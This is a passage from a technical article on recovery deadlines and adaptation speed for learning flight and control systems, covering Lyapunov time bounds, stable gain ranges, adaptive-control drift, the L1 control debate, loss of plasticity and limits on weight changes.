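The budget assumes that the error grows no faster than it would if nothing were done. This is reasonable for a chemical plant, where a safety valve that fails to open leaves the process as it was, but doubtful for a learning controller, because a network that learns the wrong correction makes the error grow faster. For example, if bad updates raise the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.6 per second from 0.7 seconds onwards, the error reaches 10 degrees after 3.95 seconds, and the handover has to begin after 2.95 seconds instead of 3.6. Engineers should therefore calculate the budget with the fastest growth that the learning could cause, which is one reason to limit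 how far and how fast learning can change the controller.

### What counts as recovered

A deadline also has to specify what the system must achieve by then. Suppose the error must be back below 0.5 degrees within 2.9 seconds. A controller that makes the aircraft swing between +3 and −3 degrees would satisfy this requirement, because the error passes through zero in every swing.

*An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) avoids this problem by using two numbers. The system must recover within a time α and then stay within its limits for at least a time β. For the aircraft, α might be 2.9 seconds and β 60 seconds. With two numbers, engineers cannot always rank one design above another. For example, one controller might recover in 2 seconds but stay within its limits for only 20 seconds, while another takes 2.5 seconds to recover but stays within them for 60.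 The method keeps both results, and the engineers have to decide which matters more.

Another fault may occur before recovery is complete. *GeoShield* (2025) addresses this for networks of computers in different regions that jointly control equipment. The system must reach a safe state within a stated time after a fault, provided that no further fault occurs before then. An attacker could disable one computer after another, each just before the system recovers from the last, so recovery from F faults may take up to F times as long. If the aircraft in the example had to survive two such faults within its 4.6 seconds, each recovery could take at most 2.3 seconds, which would leave 0.6 seconds for learning after detection, decision and handover.

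The parts of a larger system may also need separate deadlines. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates connected subsystems that must keep their average temperature above a threshold during cyberattacks. The average stayed above the threshold when the subsystems' recovery times satisfied a condition derived in the paper, but fell below it when one subsystem took longer. After a recovery, the system needed up to 3 seconds before it could withstand the next round of attacks. A complete requirement would therefore also state the shortest interval between faults that it covers.

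### What a stability proof says about time

Engineers would like to prove that a learning controller meets its recovery deadline. The usual stability proof for such a controller uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that measures how far the system is from its target. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V never increases, the system never gets further from the target by this measure.

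The update rule described earlier has such a function. Let e be the error in the aircraft's response, x the input to the network and g the adaptation gain. Let d be the error in the weight, meaning the value it should have minus the value it has. Suppose that the fixed controller reduces the response error at a rate a, while the wrong weight keeps adding to it. Then

rate of change of e = −a·e + d·x

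rate of change of d = −g·e·x

The second line is the update rule, written for continuous time. Now take V = e² + d²/g. Its rate of change is

−2a·e² + 2·e·d·x − 2·d·e·x = −2a·e²

The two terms containing the weight error cancel, and the rest is never positive. V therefore never increases, regardless of what the pilot does or how wrong the weight was at the start.

This proof gives no deadline. If the pilot leaves the stick centred, x is zero, so the response error dies away, the weight stops changing, and V stays at d²/g until the stick moves. The aircraft seems to have recovered, but the weight is still wrong and the error returns when the pilot next pulls the stick. A recovery test therefore has to include commands that use the damaged part of the aircraft.

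Jacklin considers the lack of a recovery deadline a more important weakness for certification than the difficulty of describing a damaged aircraft, because a controller that learns too slowly may be useless. Jacklin and colleagues estimate that a controller in flight may have as little as a few seconds to learn anything useful. They knew of no general method that guarantees convergence within a given time without assumptions about the starting conditions and the behaviour of the aircraft.

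With such assumptions, engineers can sometimes prove a stronger property, that V falls at a rate of at least cV for some positive number c. V then shrinks at least as fast as e<sup>−ct</sup>, and the time to get from a starting value V<sub>0</sub> to a safe value V<sub>safe</sub> is at most

(1/c) · ln(V<sub>0</sub> / V<sub>safe</sub>)

For the aircraft in the time budget, let V be the square of the pitch error. Learning begins when the error is 1.4 degrees, so V<sub>0</sub> is about 2. If the error has to fall to 0.5 degrees, V<sub>safe</sub> is 0.25. With c equal to 1 per second, recovery takes at most ln(8) / 1 = 2.1 seconds, which meets the 2.9-second deadline. The smallest c that meets the deadline is 0.72 per second. The controller's adaptation gain partly determines whether it reaches that value.

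It also depends on the aircraft, so damage can invalidate the bound. Suppose the error grows at 0.5 per second without correction, and the controller, including its learning, reduces it at 1.0 per second. The error then shrinks at 0.5 per second and its square at twice that rate, so the engineers set c = 1. Now a fault halves the effect of the control surfaces, as the jammed stabilator did for pitch. The controller reduces the error at only 0.5 per second, which balances the growth. V no longer falls, and the recovery that was supposed to take 2.1 seconds never happens, even though the software works as designed.

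The remedy is to calculate c for the worst damage the requirement covers. In this example, the controller still meets the deadline if the control surfaces lose up to 14% of their effect. With a loss of 20%, c falls to 0.6 and the bound rises to 3.5 seconds. A recovery deadline therefore has little meaning without a stated range of damage, and a wider range requires a longer deadline or a stronger controller.

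### Searching for a proof with a computer

Finding a suitable V often takes trial and error. *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) uses a computer to search for one, and applies the method to a model of a neural-network controller of the kind NASA flew. "Bounded" refers to the search, not the recovery time. The computer considers only functions of a chosen form, here the squared error plus some multiple of the squared accumulated error. It looks for a multiple, a limit on the error and a positive number ε such that V falls by at least ε per second whenever the error exceeds the limit.

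If the search succeeds, the error must come within its limit after at most V<sub>0</sub>/ε seconds, because V starts at V<sub>0</sub> and cannot fall below zero. With V<sub>0</sub> = 10 and ε = 4, that is 2.5 seconds. Tiwari states only the weaker conclusion that the error "always eventually" comes within the limit. The error can still leave again any number of times, so the bound covers only the first return.

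The method's main advantage is that it can treat the damage as unknown. The proof holds for any starting weights and any kind of damage, as long as the network's correction matches the effect of the damage to within a stated amount. This partly answers the objection that a proof describes only one aircraft. But unless the damage is small, that condition holds only after the network has learned most of the correction. The bound of V<sub>0</sub>/ε then starts at that moment, so it leaves out the learning time that the deadline is meant to limit.

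Tiwari also tried the proof without the assumption, but the computer found no ε that worked because V could fall arbitrarily slowly. It could prove only that the error approaches, in the limit, a level proportional to the network's remaining mistake, which again gives no deadline. A third proof also covered the weights, but it required both the damage and the network's input functions to stay constant. Tiwari calls the second condition a strong assumption. In flight, those functions normally vary with the aircraft's motion and controls.

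The same work shows that indirect designs, which learn a model of the aircraft, can learn slowly. Tiwari tested a common estimation method, recursive least squares, on data that carried almost no information about the error in its estimates. The estimates were still 10% wrong after 10,000 updates, which would take more than two minutes at 80 updates per second. The test case was artificial, but the simulated flight controllers produced similar data and also learned slowly until Tiwari multiplied the data by a large factor.

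Other methods directly prove a deadline for systems that can be described completely. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) defines recovery as a return to a lower-risk state within a fixed number of clock ticks. The method checks every way a single recovery period could unfold, because nobody can check every possible history of a system that may run indefinitely. It also checks that the system cannot skip the condition that triggers recovery. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) constructs a shield, a program that corrects another program's unsafe outputs, with a guaranteed recovery time. The guarantee covers a single temporary fault that matches one of the fault models the designers supplied. Both methods can establish a firm deadline for known faults, but designers of learning controllers usually want one for unknown faults.

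### Comparing the change with the capacity to recover

When no proof is available, a system could estimate from experience whether it can adapt in time. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes comparing the size of a predicted change with the size of changes the system has recovered from before. If the predicted change is larger, the system becomes more cautious before the change arrives.

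The method works in four steps:

1. A neural network condenses the most recent observations and actions into a short list of numbers, called the context, which describes the current conditions.
2. A second network predicts the context ten updates ahead. The distance between the current and the predicted context is the adaptation demand.
3. The software divides the demand by the adaptation capacity, a threshold calculated from changes during training. It considers the changes after which the rate of safety violations stayed below a tolerated level for the next 1,000 steps, and takes a high percentile of their sizes.
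4. If the ratio is above 1, the software lowers the risk it accepts for any single action. A shield replaces an action above the new limit with the least risky permitted one, or with a cautious fallback action if none is permitted. The software also subtracts a penalty for risky actions from the reward, which affects what the system learns.

For example, with invented numbers, a demand of 3 and a capacity of 2 give a ratio of 1.5. If the normal risk limit is 0.30 and the software lowers it by 0.2 for each unit of the ratio above 1, the new limit is 0.20. An action with a predicted risk of 0.25, which would normally be acceptable, is then blocked.

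Tomashevskiy tested the method in a driving simulator in which a car merges into motorway traffic. The traffic switched at random between patterns that differed in density, speed, aggressiveness and sensor noise. Each version of the system learned for 20,000 steps, and Tomashevskiy repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. A violation was a collision or a dangerously small gap in distance or time. The early violation rate covers the first 1,000 steps after each switch, the tail rate covers steps 3,000 to 5,000, and the peak is the highest rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps. The table gives the averages with 95% confidence intervals.

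| Version | Early violations | Peak risk | Tail violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without the method | 0.0690 ± 0.0069 | 0.0840 ± 0.0039 | 0.0698 ± 0.0054 |
| Changed reward only | 0.0560 ± 0.0218 | 0.0415 ± 0.0267 | 0.0598 ± 0.0054 |
| Shield only | 0.0510 ± 0.0118 | 0.0335 ± 0.0167 | 0.0308 ± 0.0064 |
| Full method | 0.0440 ± 0.0103 | 0.0535 ± 0.0098 | 0.0402 ± 0.0031 |

The full method had 36% fewer early violations than the baseline, a difference well outside the confidence intervals. The shield alone had lower peak and tail risk than the full method. Its early violation rate was slightly higher, but the intervals overlap so much that the experiment does not show any benefit from adding the changed reward to the shield.

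The experiment does not measure recovery from a change. At every step the traffic had a 50% chance of switching, so a pattern lasted two steps on average and an "early" window of 1,000 steps contained about 500 further switches. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows can contain other switches and do not isolate recovery from a single one. The baseline figures are consistent with this. A car recovering from a change should have more frequent violations soon after a switch than later, but the two rates were almost equal, at 0.0690 and 0.0698. Even in Tomashevskiy's slowest setting, with a 1% chance of switching per step, a window contained about ten further switches. A proper test would keep the traffic pattern constant until the violation rate settled, change the pattern once, and count the steps until the rate returned to its old level and stayed there.

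A separate problem is that the formula for the capacity threshold uses only the changes from which the system recovered. Suppose the system recovers from changes of size 1, 2, 3 and 9, but fails after every change from 4 to 8. Perhaps the change of size 9 happened to lead to light traffic. A high percentile of the successes is close to 9, so the software treats changes of 4 to 8 as manageable. A safer rule would also count the failures and set the threshold where they begin to appear, here just above 3.

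The study therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a car which becomes more cautious on this signal commits fewer violations in constantly changing traffic. Part of the improvement may simply come from more cautious driving, since Tomashevskiy does not fully report how well the car still performed its task. Comparing the change with the capacity to recover is still useful for framing a requirement, because engineers must then state how large a change the deadline covers. But the method requires predicting the change, which may be possible when traffic gradually becomes denser but not when a stabilator jams without warning.

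### Guaranteed, probable and average recovery times

"Recovery within 2.9 seconds" can apply to every fault in a stated range, to a stated share of faults, or to the average recovery time. Only the first is a worst-case deadline, and engineers need a proof or an exhaustive check to show that a system meets it. The second is a high-probability bound, which they can estimate from tests.

Suppose a controller recovers in 2.0 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. The average is well within the deadline. To find out how many recoveries might miss it, engineers can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution of recovery times. At least a share p of recoveries take no longer than

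mean + √(p / (1 − p)) × standard deviation

For p = 90% the square root is 3, and the bound is exactly 2.9 seconds. For p = 99% the square root is almost 10, and the bound is 5.0 seconds. The engineers can therefore use these two statistics alone to promise the deadline for 90% of faults, but not for 99%. To promise it for a larger share of faults, they need to know more about the slowest recoveries.

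*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) applies this inequality to teams of AI agents but prints the fraction under the square root upside down. For p = 90%, the printed formula gives a bound of 2.1 seconds in this example, but the inequality guarantees this bound for only 10% of recoveries.

The mean time to recovery for agentic systems (MTTR-A), a measure proposed by Or, adds up the time to detect that the agents have gone off course, decide on a remedy and carry it out. In 200 runs with simulated delays, the median recovery took 6.21 seconds, but a tenth of the runs took more than 10.73 seconds. In most of the slowest runs, a person had to approve the remedy, and the median for runs that needed approval was 12.22 seconds. The slow cases may be a distinct group, possibly the most serious one, and an average does not show them separately.

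An average recovery time can also leave out the failures. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) describes an AI agent that worked through questions in 30 steps, looking up evidence as it went. From the fifth step on, its search tool returned results for a different question. The mean time to recovery was 4 steps, but this average covers only the episodes in which the agent recovered. The monitor detected the problem in 95 of 120 episodes (79%), and the agent recovered in about three of those 95 (3%). Recovery time was also measured from detection, which came an average of 7.81 steps after the fault. Recovery meant only that the agent's internal signals had settled down, not that it had answered the question correctly.

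A requirement based on this average could favour the worse design. When Or removed the agent's ability to return to an earlier state, the agent recovered in 11% of detected cases instead of 3%, but its mean recovery time rose to 9.62 steps. A 5-step limit on the mean would accept the original agent and reject the modified one, even though the modified one recovered more often. Mean time to recovery is useful for estimating a service's availability, but a safety requirement should measure time from the fault and count every failure to recover as a missed deadline.

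The acceptable share of missed deadlines depends on how often faults occur. Jacklin notes that certification authorities often want failure rates below one in a billion for a system without a backup. Suppose this applies to each flight hour and the relevant faults occur once in 100,000 hours. The controller may then miss its deadline after at most one fault in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would have to simulate about 30,000 faults without a miss, and the simulated faults would have to resemble those that occur in service. If the controller recovers too slowly to pass, engineers can raise the adaptation gain, but faster learning can itself make an aircraft unstable.

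## Why adaptation can be too slow or too fast

A recovery deadline sets a minimum for the adaptation gain, because a learner with a lower gain doesn't finish adapting in time. The need for stability sets a maximum. Engineers have to choose a gain between the two, but for some systems no gain meets both limits.

### The range of usable gains

In a simple example, a learner has one weight and an input that is always 1. The correct weight is 1 and its weight starts at 0, so the error starts at 1. Each update adds gain × error to the weight, which multiplies the error by (1 − gain). After n updates the error is (1 − gain)<sup>n</sup>.

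Suppose the learner makes 50 updates per second and has the 2.9 seconds from the time budget above. That allows 145 updates. If the error must fall to 5% of its starting value, then

(1 − gain)<sup>145</sup> ≤ 0.05

which requires a gain of at least about 0.0205.

If every update used the current error, the learner would be stable for any gain between 0 and 2. With a gain of 1, it corrects the whole error in one step. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots on every update, but by less each time. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last.

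In practice the error arrives late, because sensors, computers and control surfaces all take time. A learner that sees the error d updates late goes on correcting errors it has already removed. It is stable only if

gain < 2cos(dπ / (2d + 1))

Without delay this gives 2 again. With a delay of 5 updates, or 0.1 seconds, it gives about 0.285.

The formula comes from the borderline case, in which the error keeps swinging without growing or shrinking. θ is the part of a full swing (360°) that passes in one update. From one update to the next, the error changes by at most 2sin(θ/2) times the peak error. The update rule makes this change equal to the gain times the error d updates ago, so the gain is 2sin(θ/2). The timing must also match, which happens when d + ½ updates cover a quarter of a swing. Then θ = 180° / (2d + 1), and substituting this into the expression for the gain gives the formula.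 With a delay of 5 updates, a full swing takes 22 updates, or 0.44 seconds.

The recovery deadline lowers the maximum gain further, because the swings also have to die out in time. With this delay, they fall below 5% within 2.9 seconds only if the gain is less than about 0.24.

A high gain also amplifies measurement noise. If the noise has variance s² and there is no delay, the weight keeps fluctuating with variance gain × s² / (2 − gain). With a delay, the variance is larger and grows without bound as the gain approaches the stability limit.

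| Gain | Time to cut the error to 5%, no delay | Remaining scatter of the weight (standard deviation), no delay | Behaviour with a delay of 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.0 s | 0.07 s | Settles smoothly but misses the deadline |
| 0.0205 | 2.9 s | 0.10 s | Settles smoothly |
| 0.1 | 0.6 s | 0.23 s | Overshoots, then settles |
| 0.3 | 0.2 s | 0.42 s | Swings grow without limit |

(In the third column, s is the standard deviation of the noise. Elsewhere it stands for seconds.)

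The usable range of gains, from 0.0205 to 0.24, holds only for an input of 1. In general, an update removes a fraction of the error equal to gain × input², because the input enters once when the network calculates its output and again when the rule changes the weight. The highest usable gain is about 12 times the lowest, so a fixed gain works only if the input varies in size by a factor of no more than about 3.4. A pilot's stick movements vary by much more. Designers can divide the gain by the square of the input to compensate, but this doesn't help when the stick is centred and there is no input to learn from.

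A faster computer is of limited help because it lowers both the minimum gain and the stability limit. At 80 updates per second, the minimum gain falls to about 0.013, but the same 0.1-second delay lasts 8 updates, which lowers the stability limit to about 0.185. To widen the range of usable gains, engineers have to shorten the delay or extend the deadline.

Where no gain is both fast and stable enough, a fixed response to a direct measurement may work instead. In *Passive Fault Tolerance through Tension-to-Thrust Feed-Forward*, Hajieghrary and Schmitt (2026) simulated five drones carrying a 10-kilogram load on cables. When a cable snaps, the other drones have to respond within one swing of the load, about 2.24 seconds. Each drone adds its own measured cable tension to its thrust command, so it takes up its new share of the load at the next control update without learning anything. The load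 recovered within one swing, and an additional adaptive layer made no material difference. This works because the tension directly indicates how much extra thrust the drone needs, but no such measurement is available for a jammed stabilator.

### Dynamics left out of the model

The lag in a real aircraft varies with how fast the commands change, because the wings and fuselage bend and the actuators respond later and more weakly to fast commands than to slow ones. Designers leave much of this behaviour out of their equations and call it unmodelled dynamics. As commands oscillate faster, the response falls further behind, until at some frequency it is half a cycle late and a correction meant to oppose the oscillation reinforces it.

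A high adaptation gain makes this more likely because the learner reacts strongly to fast oscillations. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) shows that the delay an adaptive controller can tolerate shrinks as its gain rises, and gives the crash of NASA's X-15 rocket plane as an example of lost robustness. But a low gain may make adaptation too slow. *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System* (Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues) argues that the first two to three seconds after a failure decide whether the aircraft stays in the range of flight conditions for which accurate models exist.

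Even a moderate gain does not guarantee stability. The best-known demonstration is a simulation by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They controlled a simple system whose response to a steady command of 1 settles at 2, with a time constant of one second. The controller has two weights:

command = k<sub>r</sub> × reference + k<sub>y</sub> × measured response

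The reference is the signal the system should follow. Proofs available at the time guaranteed that this kind of adaptive controller would be stable. Rohrs and colleagues then added dynamics that the design ignored. These were heavily damped and decayed with a time constant of about a fifteenth of a second, so they looked harmless. The adaptation gain was 1, and the weights started at values that would have kept the system stable if they had not been adapted.

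| Reference | Disturbance in the measured response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Oscillation and weights grow, then instability |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Response seems to settle, k<sub>y</sub> drifts, then instability |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | Response settles for a long time, k<sub>y</sub> drifts, then instability |

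At 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles per second, the response is half a cycle late. A designer can keep signals at this frequency out of the reference, but not out of the disturbances. The failures in the last two rows are more troubling because the frequency was not critical and the response looked good until shortly before they occurred.

The drift occurs because the update rule multiplies the error by the input. A sensor disturbance n enters the error as −n, because the error is desired minus measured, and enters the input as +n. Their product therefore contains −n², which is negative whether n is positive or negative, so the disturbance pushes k<sub>y</sub> downwards even if its average is zero. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the response. If the disturbance is half as large, the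 system takes four times as long to become unstable, but it still does so if the disturbance persists.

The drift does not show in the response, because one weight can compensate for the other. When the reference and the response are both 2, the weights k<sub>r</sub> = 1.5 and k<sub>y</sub> = −1 give a command of 1, and so do 18.5 and −18. But with fixed weights this system becomes unstable once k<sub>y</sub> falls below about −17, so the second pair fails at the next small disturbance. A monitor that checks only the tracking error would not detect the problem until shortly before the failure.

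Karl Johan Åström, a pioneer of adaptive control, offered a different diagnosis in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant reference contains only enough information to determine one weight, but the controller was adjusting two, so disturbances moved the weights along a line of equally good pairs. A reference that oscillates slowly and strongly enough would determine both. The two accounts are compatible, since Rohrs and colleagues identify what moves the weights and Åström explains why nothing corrects the drift.

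Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 version of their paper, which has the same title, accepts them where a known stable backup controller or another safety net is available.

### Repairs and their costs

A dead zone, which pauses learning while the error is small, prevents drift only if the disturbances are smaller than its width. Another group of repairs adds a damping term that pulls the weights back towards zero:

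- Sigma-modification: weight change = gain × error × input − σ × weight
- E-modification: weight change = gain × error × input − ν × |error| × weight

The designer chooses σ and ν, which are small positive numbers. In both cases, drift stops where the pull balances the push from the disturbance.

The pull also acts on weights that are correct. In the one-weight example with a gain of 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the weight settles at 0.1 / 0.11, or about 0.91, and 9% of the error remains. E-modification avoids this if ν is small enough, because its pull disappears along with the error. The weight reaches 1 with ν = 0.05, but with ν = 0.2 it stops at 0.5, where push and pull cancel, and half the error remains. A designer who doesn't know how large the disturbances will be has to guess how strong to make the pull.

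Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, repeated the Rohrs experiment on a small drone. An adaptive controller with four weights adjusted the turn-rate commands sent to a commercial autopilot, and software added artificial dynamics to the measured turn rate. Without a safeguard against drift, the weights drifted in flight until the controller commanded turns of more than 100 degrees per second. They diverged slowly even in a flight without the artificial dynamics. With e-modification, one such safeguard, the weights stayed bounded and the drone remained stable, but the drone no longer followed even the constant part of the commanded turn.

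The same team used the drone's real flight hardware to simulate a jam in the left aileron, one of the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. They later freed the aileron.

| Controller | Recovery after the jam | After the aileron came free |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot alone | About 20 s | Recovery time not given |
| Adaptive, no repairs | About 20 s | Weights drifted, unstable |
| Adaptive with e-modification | About 35 s | Stable, recovered after 50 s |
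| L1 adaptive | 15 s | Stable, recovered after 15 s |

The repair removed the instability but made recovery slower than with no adaptation. Dobrokhodov and colleagues point out that more tuning might have improved the tracking, so the figures are better evidence of the trade-off's direction than of its size. The unrepaired controller handled the jam well but failed when the jam cleared, which is why a recovery test should include the end of a fault.

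Another repair is to limit the weights themselves. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that such limits keep all signals bounded for any reference signal in a class of simple systems that includes the Rohrs example. Newer proofs cover more complicated systems but still have to assume that the ignored dynamics are small. The theorem in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) holds only while those dynamics stay below a fixed threshold that depends on the system. The error of a neural network that approximates the system must also stay below the threshold. Damage could push either one past it. A bounded signal may also be far outside its safe limits.

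### When good control leaves little to learn from

An indirect design, which estimates how strongly the aircraft responds to commands, can fit sensor noise once control is good and commands are small. Suppose the true effectiveness is 0.5 and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A least-squares estimate from 100 measurements has a standard deviation of 0.2 / (10 × √100), or 0.002, with commands of size 10, but 0.2 with commands of size 0.1. In the second case, the estimate could easily be 0.3 or 0.7, and a controller that divides by 0.3 would command 67% too much at the next large stick movement.

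The standard solution is persistent excitation, which means input that keeps varying enough to determine every weight. For a single weight, the sum of the squared inputs over every interval of some fixed length must exceed a positive minimum. For several weights, this must hold for every combination of the weights. A reference and response that both stay at 2 don't meet this condition, because they can't be used to determine the difference between k<sub>r</sub> and k<sub>y</sub>.

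If the pilot's commands don't vary enough, the software can add a test signal. In the example, test commands of size 2 reduce the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.01. But they also make the damaged aircraft accelerate back and forth by 1 degree per second squared, an error the controller is supposed to prevent.

Xargay and colleagues reject the method for flight control. They warn that strong excitation can couple motion about different axes, cause harmful interactions with the pilot and make the structure vibrate, and could make matters worse for an impaired aircraft. Frequency also matters, because the oscillation at 16.1 radians per second that destabilised the Rohrs example counts as excitation by the usual definition. Rohrs and colleagues therefore ask for excitation that is mainly slow and strong enough to outweigh the disturbances, but they caution that it does not solve every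 problem.

The alternative, which Åström also mentions, is to measure the excitation and stop learning when it is too low. This doesn't disturb the aircraft, and engineers can write it as a testable requirement. For example, the weights may change only if the sum of squared inputs over the last two seconds exceeds a stated value. However, a fault during steady flight remains uncorrected until the next manoeuvre, so engineers have to specify whether the recovery deadline is measured from the fault or from the first command that reveals it.

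### Learning fast and filtering the result

L1 adaptive control, named after a mathematical measure used in its proofs, is an attempt to escape the conflict between speed and stability. The version on the drone works in four steps:

1. A predictor calculates the turn rate that a well-behaved drone would show, given the command and the current estimate of all disturbances and modelling errors combined.
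2. The software compares the prediction with the measured turn rate and updates the estimate with a very high gain, in this case 30,000. The weights of the ordinary adaptive controller had gains between 2 and 10, although the two sets of figures belong to different equations.
3. A low-pass filter removes fast variations from the estimate.
4. The controller subtracts the filtered estimate from the command.

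The estimate can change quickly, but only its slow part reaches the aircraft. In the University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, the developers state that this separates adaptation from robustness and allows arbitrarily fast adaptation while preserving some tolerance for delay. According to Xargay and colleagues, only the computer then limits the speed of adaptation. *Robust Adaptive MPC in the Presence of Nonlinear Time-Varying Uncertainties* (2026) repeats the claim almost word for word.

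In the drone flights with artificial dynamics, the L1 controller remained stable and followed the constant part of the command, which the version with e-modification could not do. Xargay and colleagues report a test in a NASA simulator in which pilots had to bring a model airliner to a given angle of attack while software progressively removed its natural stability. Once none was left, the pilots rated the L1 controller as predictable despite some oscillation, whereas the conventional controller bordered on uncontrollable.

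But fast estimation does not guarantee fast recovery, because the correction still has to pass through the filter. The drone's filter had a bandwidth of 0.6 radians per second. A first-order filter with this bandwidth takes ln(20) / 0.6, or about 5 seconds, to pass 95% of a sudden change. Passing 95% within 2.9 seconds would require a bandwidth of at least 1.03 radians per second, and the filter would then let through more of the fast variation it is meant to remove. The conflict therefore remains, but it now depends on the choice of filter instead of the gain. Xargay and colleagues also say that the filter sets the trade-off between performance and robustness.

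Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) found in *L1-Adaptive Control* that, for a simple system whose full state can be measured, adding the L1 filter to an adaptive controller worsens its performance and guaranteed stability margins. They add that very high gains can cause numerical instability in the computer and make the controller less robust to unmodelled dynamics.

Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, argue that the learning contributes nothing lasting. Their derivation is short for a system with a single state. Let x be the deviation from the target, u the command and θ the unknown property of the system, and let a and k be positive numbers that the designer chooses. Then

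rate of change of x = −a·x + u − θ·x

The L1 controller replaces θ with its estimate and filters the result:

rate of change of u = −k·(u − estimate·x)

The first equation shows that u − θ·x equals the rate of change of x plus a·x. Inserting this into the second and integrating over time gives

u = −k·x − k·a·(integral of x) + k·(integral of the estimation error times x)

plus a constant that depends on the starting values. The terms with x and its integral form an ordinary proportional-integral (PI) controller, one of the oldest fixed designs, and its settings do not contain θ. Only the last integral depends on learning. Ortega and Panteley prove that the product inside it, the estimation error times x, fades to zero if all signals stay bounded. They also prove that if the PI controller cannot stabilise the system, neither can the L1 controller. In their view, L1 control succeeds in practice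 because PI controllers are robust and cancel constant disturbances well.

The University of Illinois group that developed L1 control called the theoretical claims in this criticism and in the paper by Ioannou and colleagues "plainly wrong" and published a detailed rebuttal. But the two sides are closer on one point than this suggests, because Ortega and Panteley quote an earlier paper by L1's developers that says their controllers approximate a linear controller that doesn't adapt. The formal equivalence above covers linear systems with a fully measured state, so it doesn't establish how L1 control behaves on an aircraft near a stall. A fair test would fly the L1 controller and its equivalent fixed controller with the same faults.

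Equivalence to a fixed controller would help with a safety requirement, because engineers could calculate the fixed controller's gain and phase margins by established methods, which they can't do for most learning controllers. But they would also have less reason to include the learning.

### Networks that learn more slowly with age

All these calculations assume that a given gain produces the same speed of learning throughout the system's life. This holds for the one-weight learner, whose error shrinks by the same factor however long it has been running. It may not hold for deep networks, which pass signals through several layers of adjustable weights.

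In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of image apart. Although the tasks did not get harder, accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the level of a network with no hidden layers. The networks had lost some of their ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is that some units come to output zero for every input, so the weights on that output stop changing. Resetting a small share of little-used units during training largely preserved the ability to learn.

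Two studies in 2025 looked for deeper causes of networks losing their ability to learn. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues identified two conditions that ordinary training does not escape: units that have stopped responding and units that duplicate each other. They also found that some properties that help a network generalise in a fixed setting contribute to the loss when the setting changes. In reinforcement learning, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues linked the loss to unintended changes in a network's output for data outside the current training batch. Networks trained to limit these changes retained more of their ability to learn.

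These experiments measured performance on new tasks, not recovery after a fault, but even a modest slowdown in recovery could make a system miss its deadline. Suppose the one-weight learner has a gain of 0.03 at release and recovers in 99 updates, or 2.0 seconds. If ageing reduces its effective gain by a third, to 0.02, it needs 149 updates, or 3.0 seconds, and misses the 2.9-second deadline. Its performance between faults might not change. Engineers could detect the slowdown by copying the current network at regular intervals and timing the copy's recovery from a simulated fault. If the copy recovers too slowly, they can reload the weights from release, but the system then loses what it has learned since.

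## Limiting how far and how fast the weights change

A low adaptation gain alone does not keep weight changes small, because the error it multiplies has no limit. Suppose a failing sensor makes an error of 5 read as 500. With a gain of 0.002 and an input of 10, a single update changes the weight by 10, although compensating for the jammed stabilator requires a change of only 1. Engineers therefore add limits that hold however large the error becomes.

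### Four limits

The table lists four such limits, with invented values for the stabilator example.

| Limit | Rule in the example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Range for each weight | The weight stays between 0 and 1.5 | A combination of permitted weights may be unsafe |
| Rate limit | The weight changes by at most 0.3 per second | A slow drift can continue indefinitely |
| Cap on the learned output | The network adds at most 12 degrees per second squared to the command | A wrong correction below the cap passes |
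| Safe weight set | The weights stay in a region for which engineers have proved a safety property | The proof may not cover the actual conditions |

The software enforces each limit by correcting any value that breaks it. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and an update would raise it to 0.6. At 80 updates per second, the rate limit allows a change of 0.3 / 80 = 0.00375, so the new weight is 0.50375, which is within the range. If the pilot commands 30, the network's contribution would be 15.1, so the software cuts it to the limit of 12.

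An output cap can distort learning. While the output is at its cap, the damaged aircraft still responds too weakly, so the update rule keeps raising the weight past the correct value of 1, up to 1.5. When the pilot later commands 6, the network adds 9, which is below the cap, and the aircraft delivers 7.5 instead of 6. The software should therefore stop learning while the output is at its cap.

If an update would take the weights outside the safe set, the software moves them to the nearest point in the set. This is called projection. It is easiest when the set is a box, meaning one interval for each weight, because the software only has to move each weight that falls outside its interval to the nearest endpoint.

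Ranges for individual weights form a safe weight set only once someone has proved that every combination of values inside them is safe. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, and the engineers limit the weight on each signal to 1.5 because a larger correction would be dangerous. If both weights reach 1.5, the total correction is twice the intended maximum.

### Choosing a rate limit

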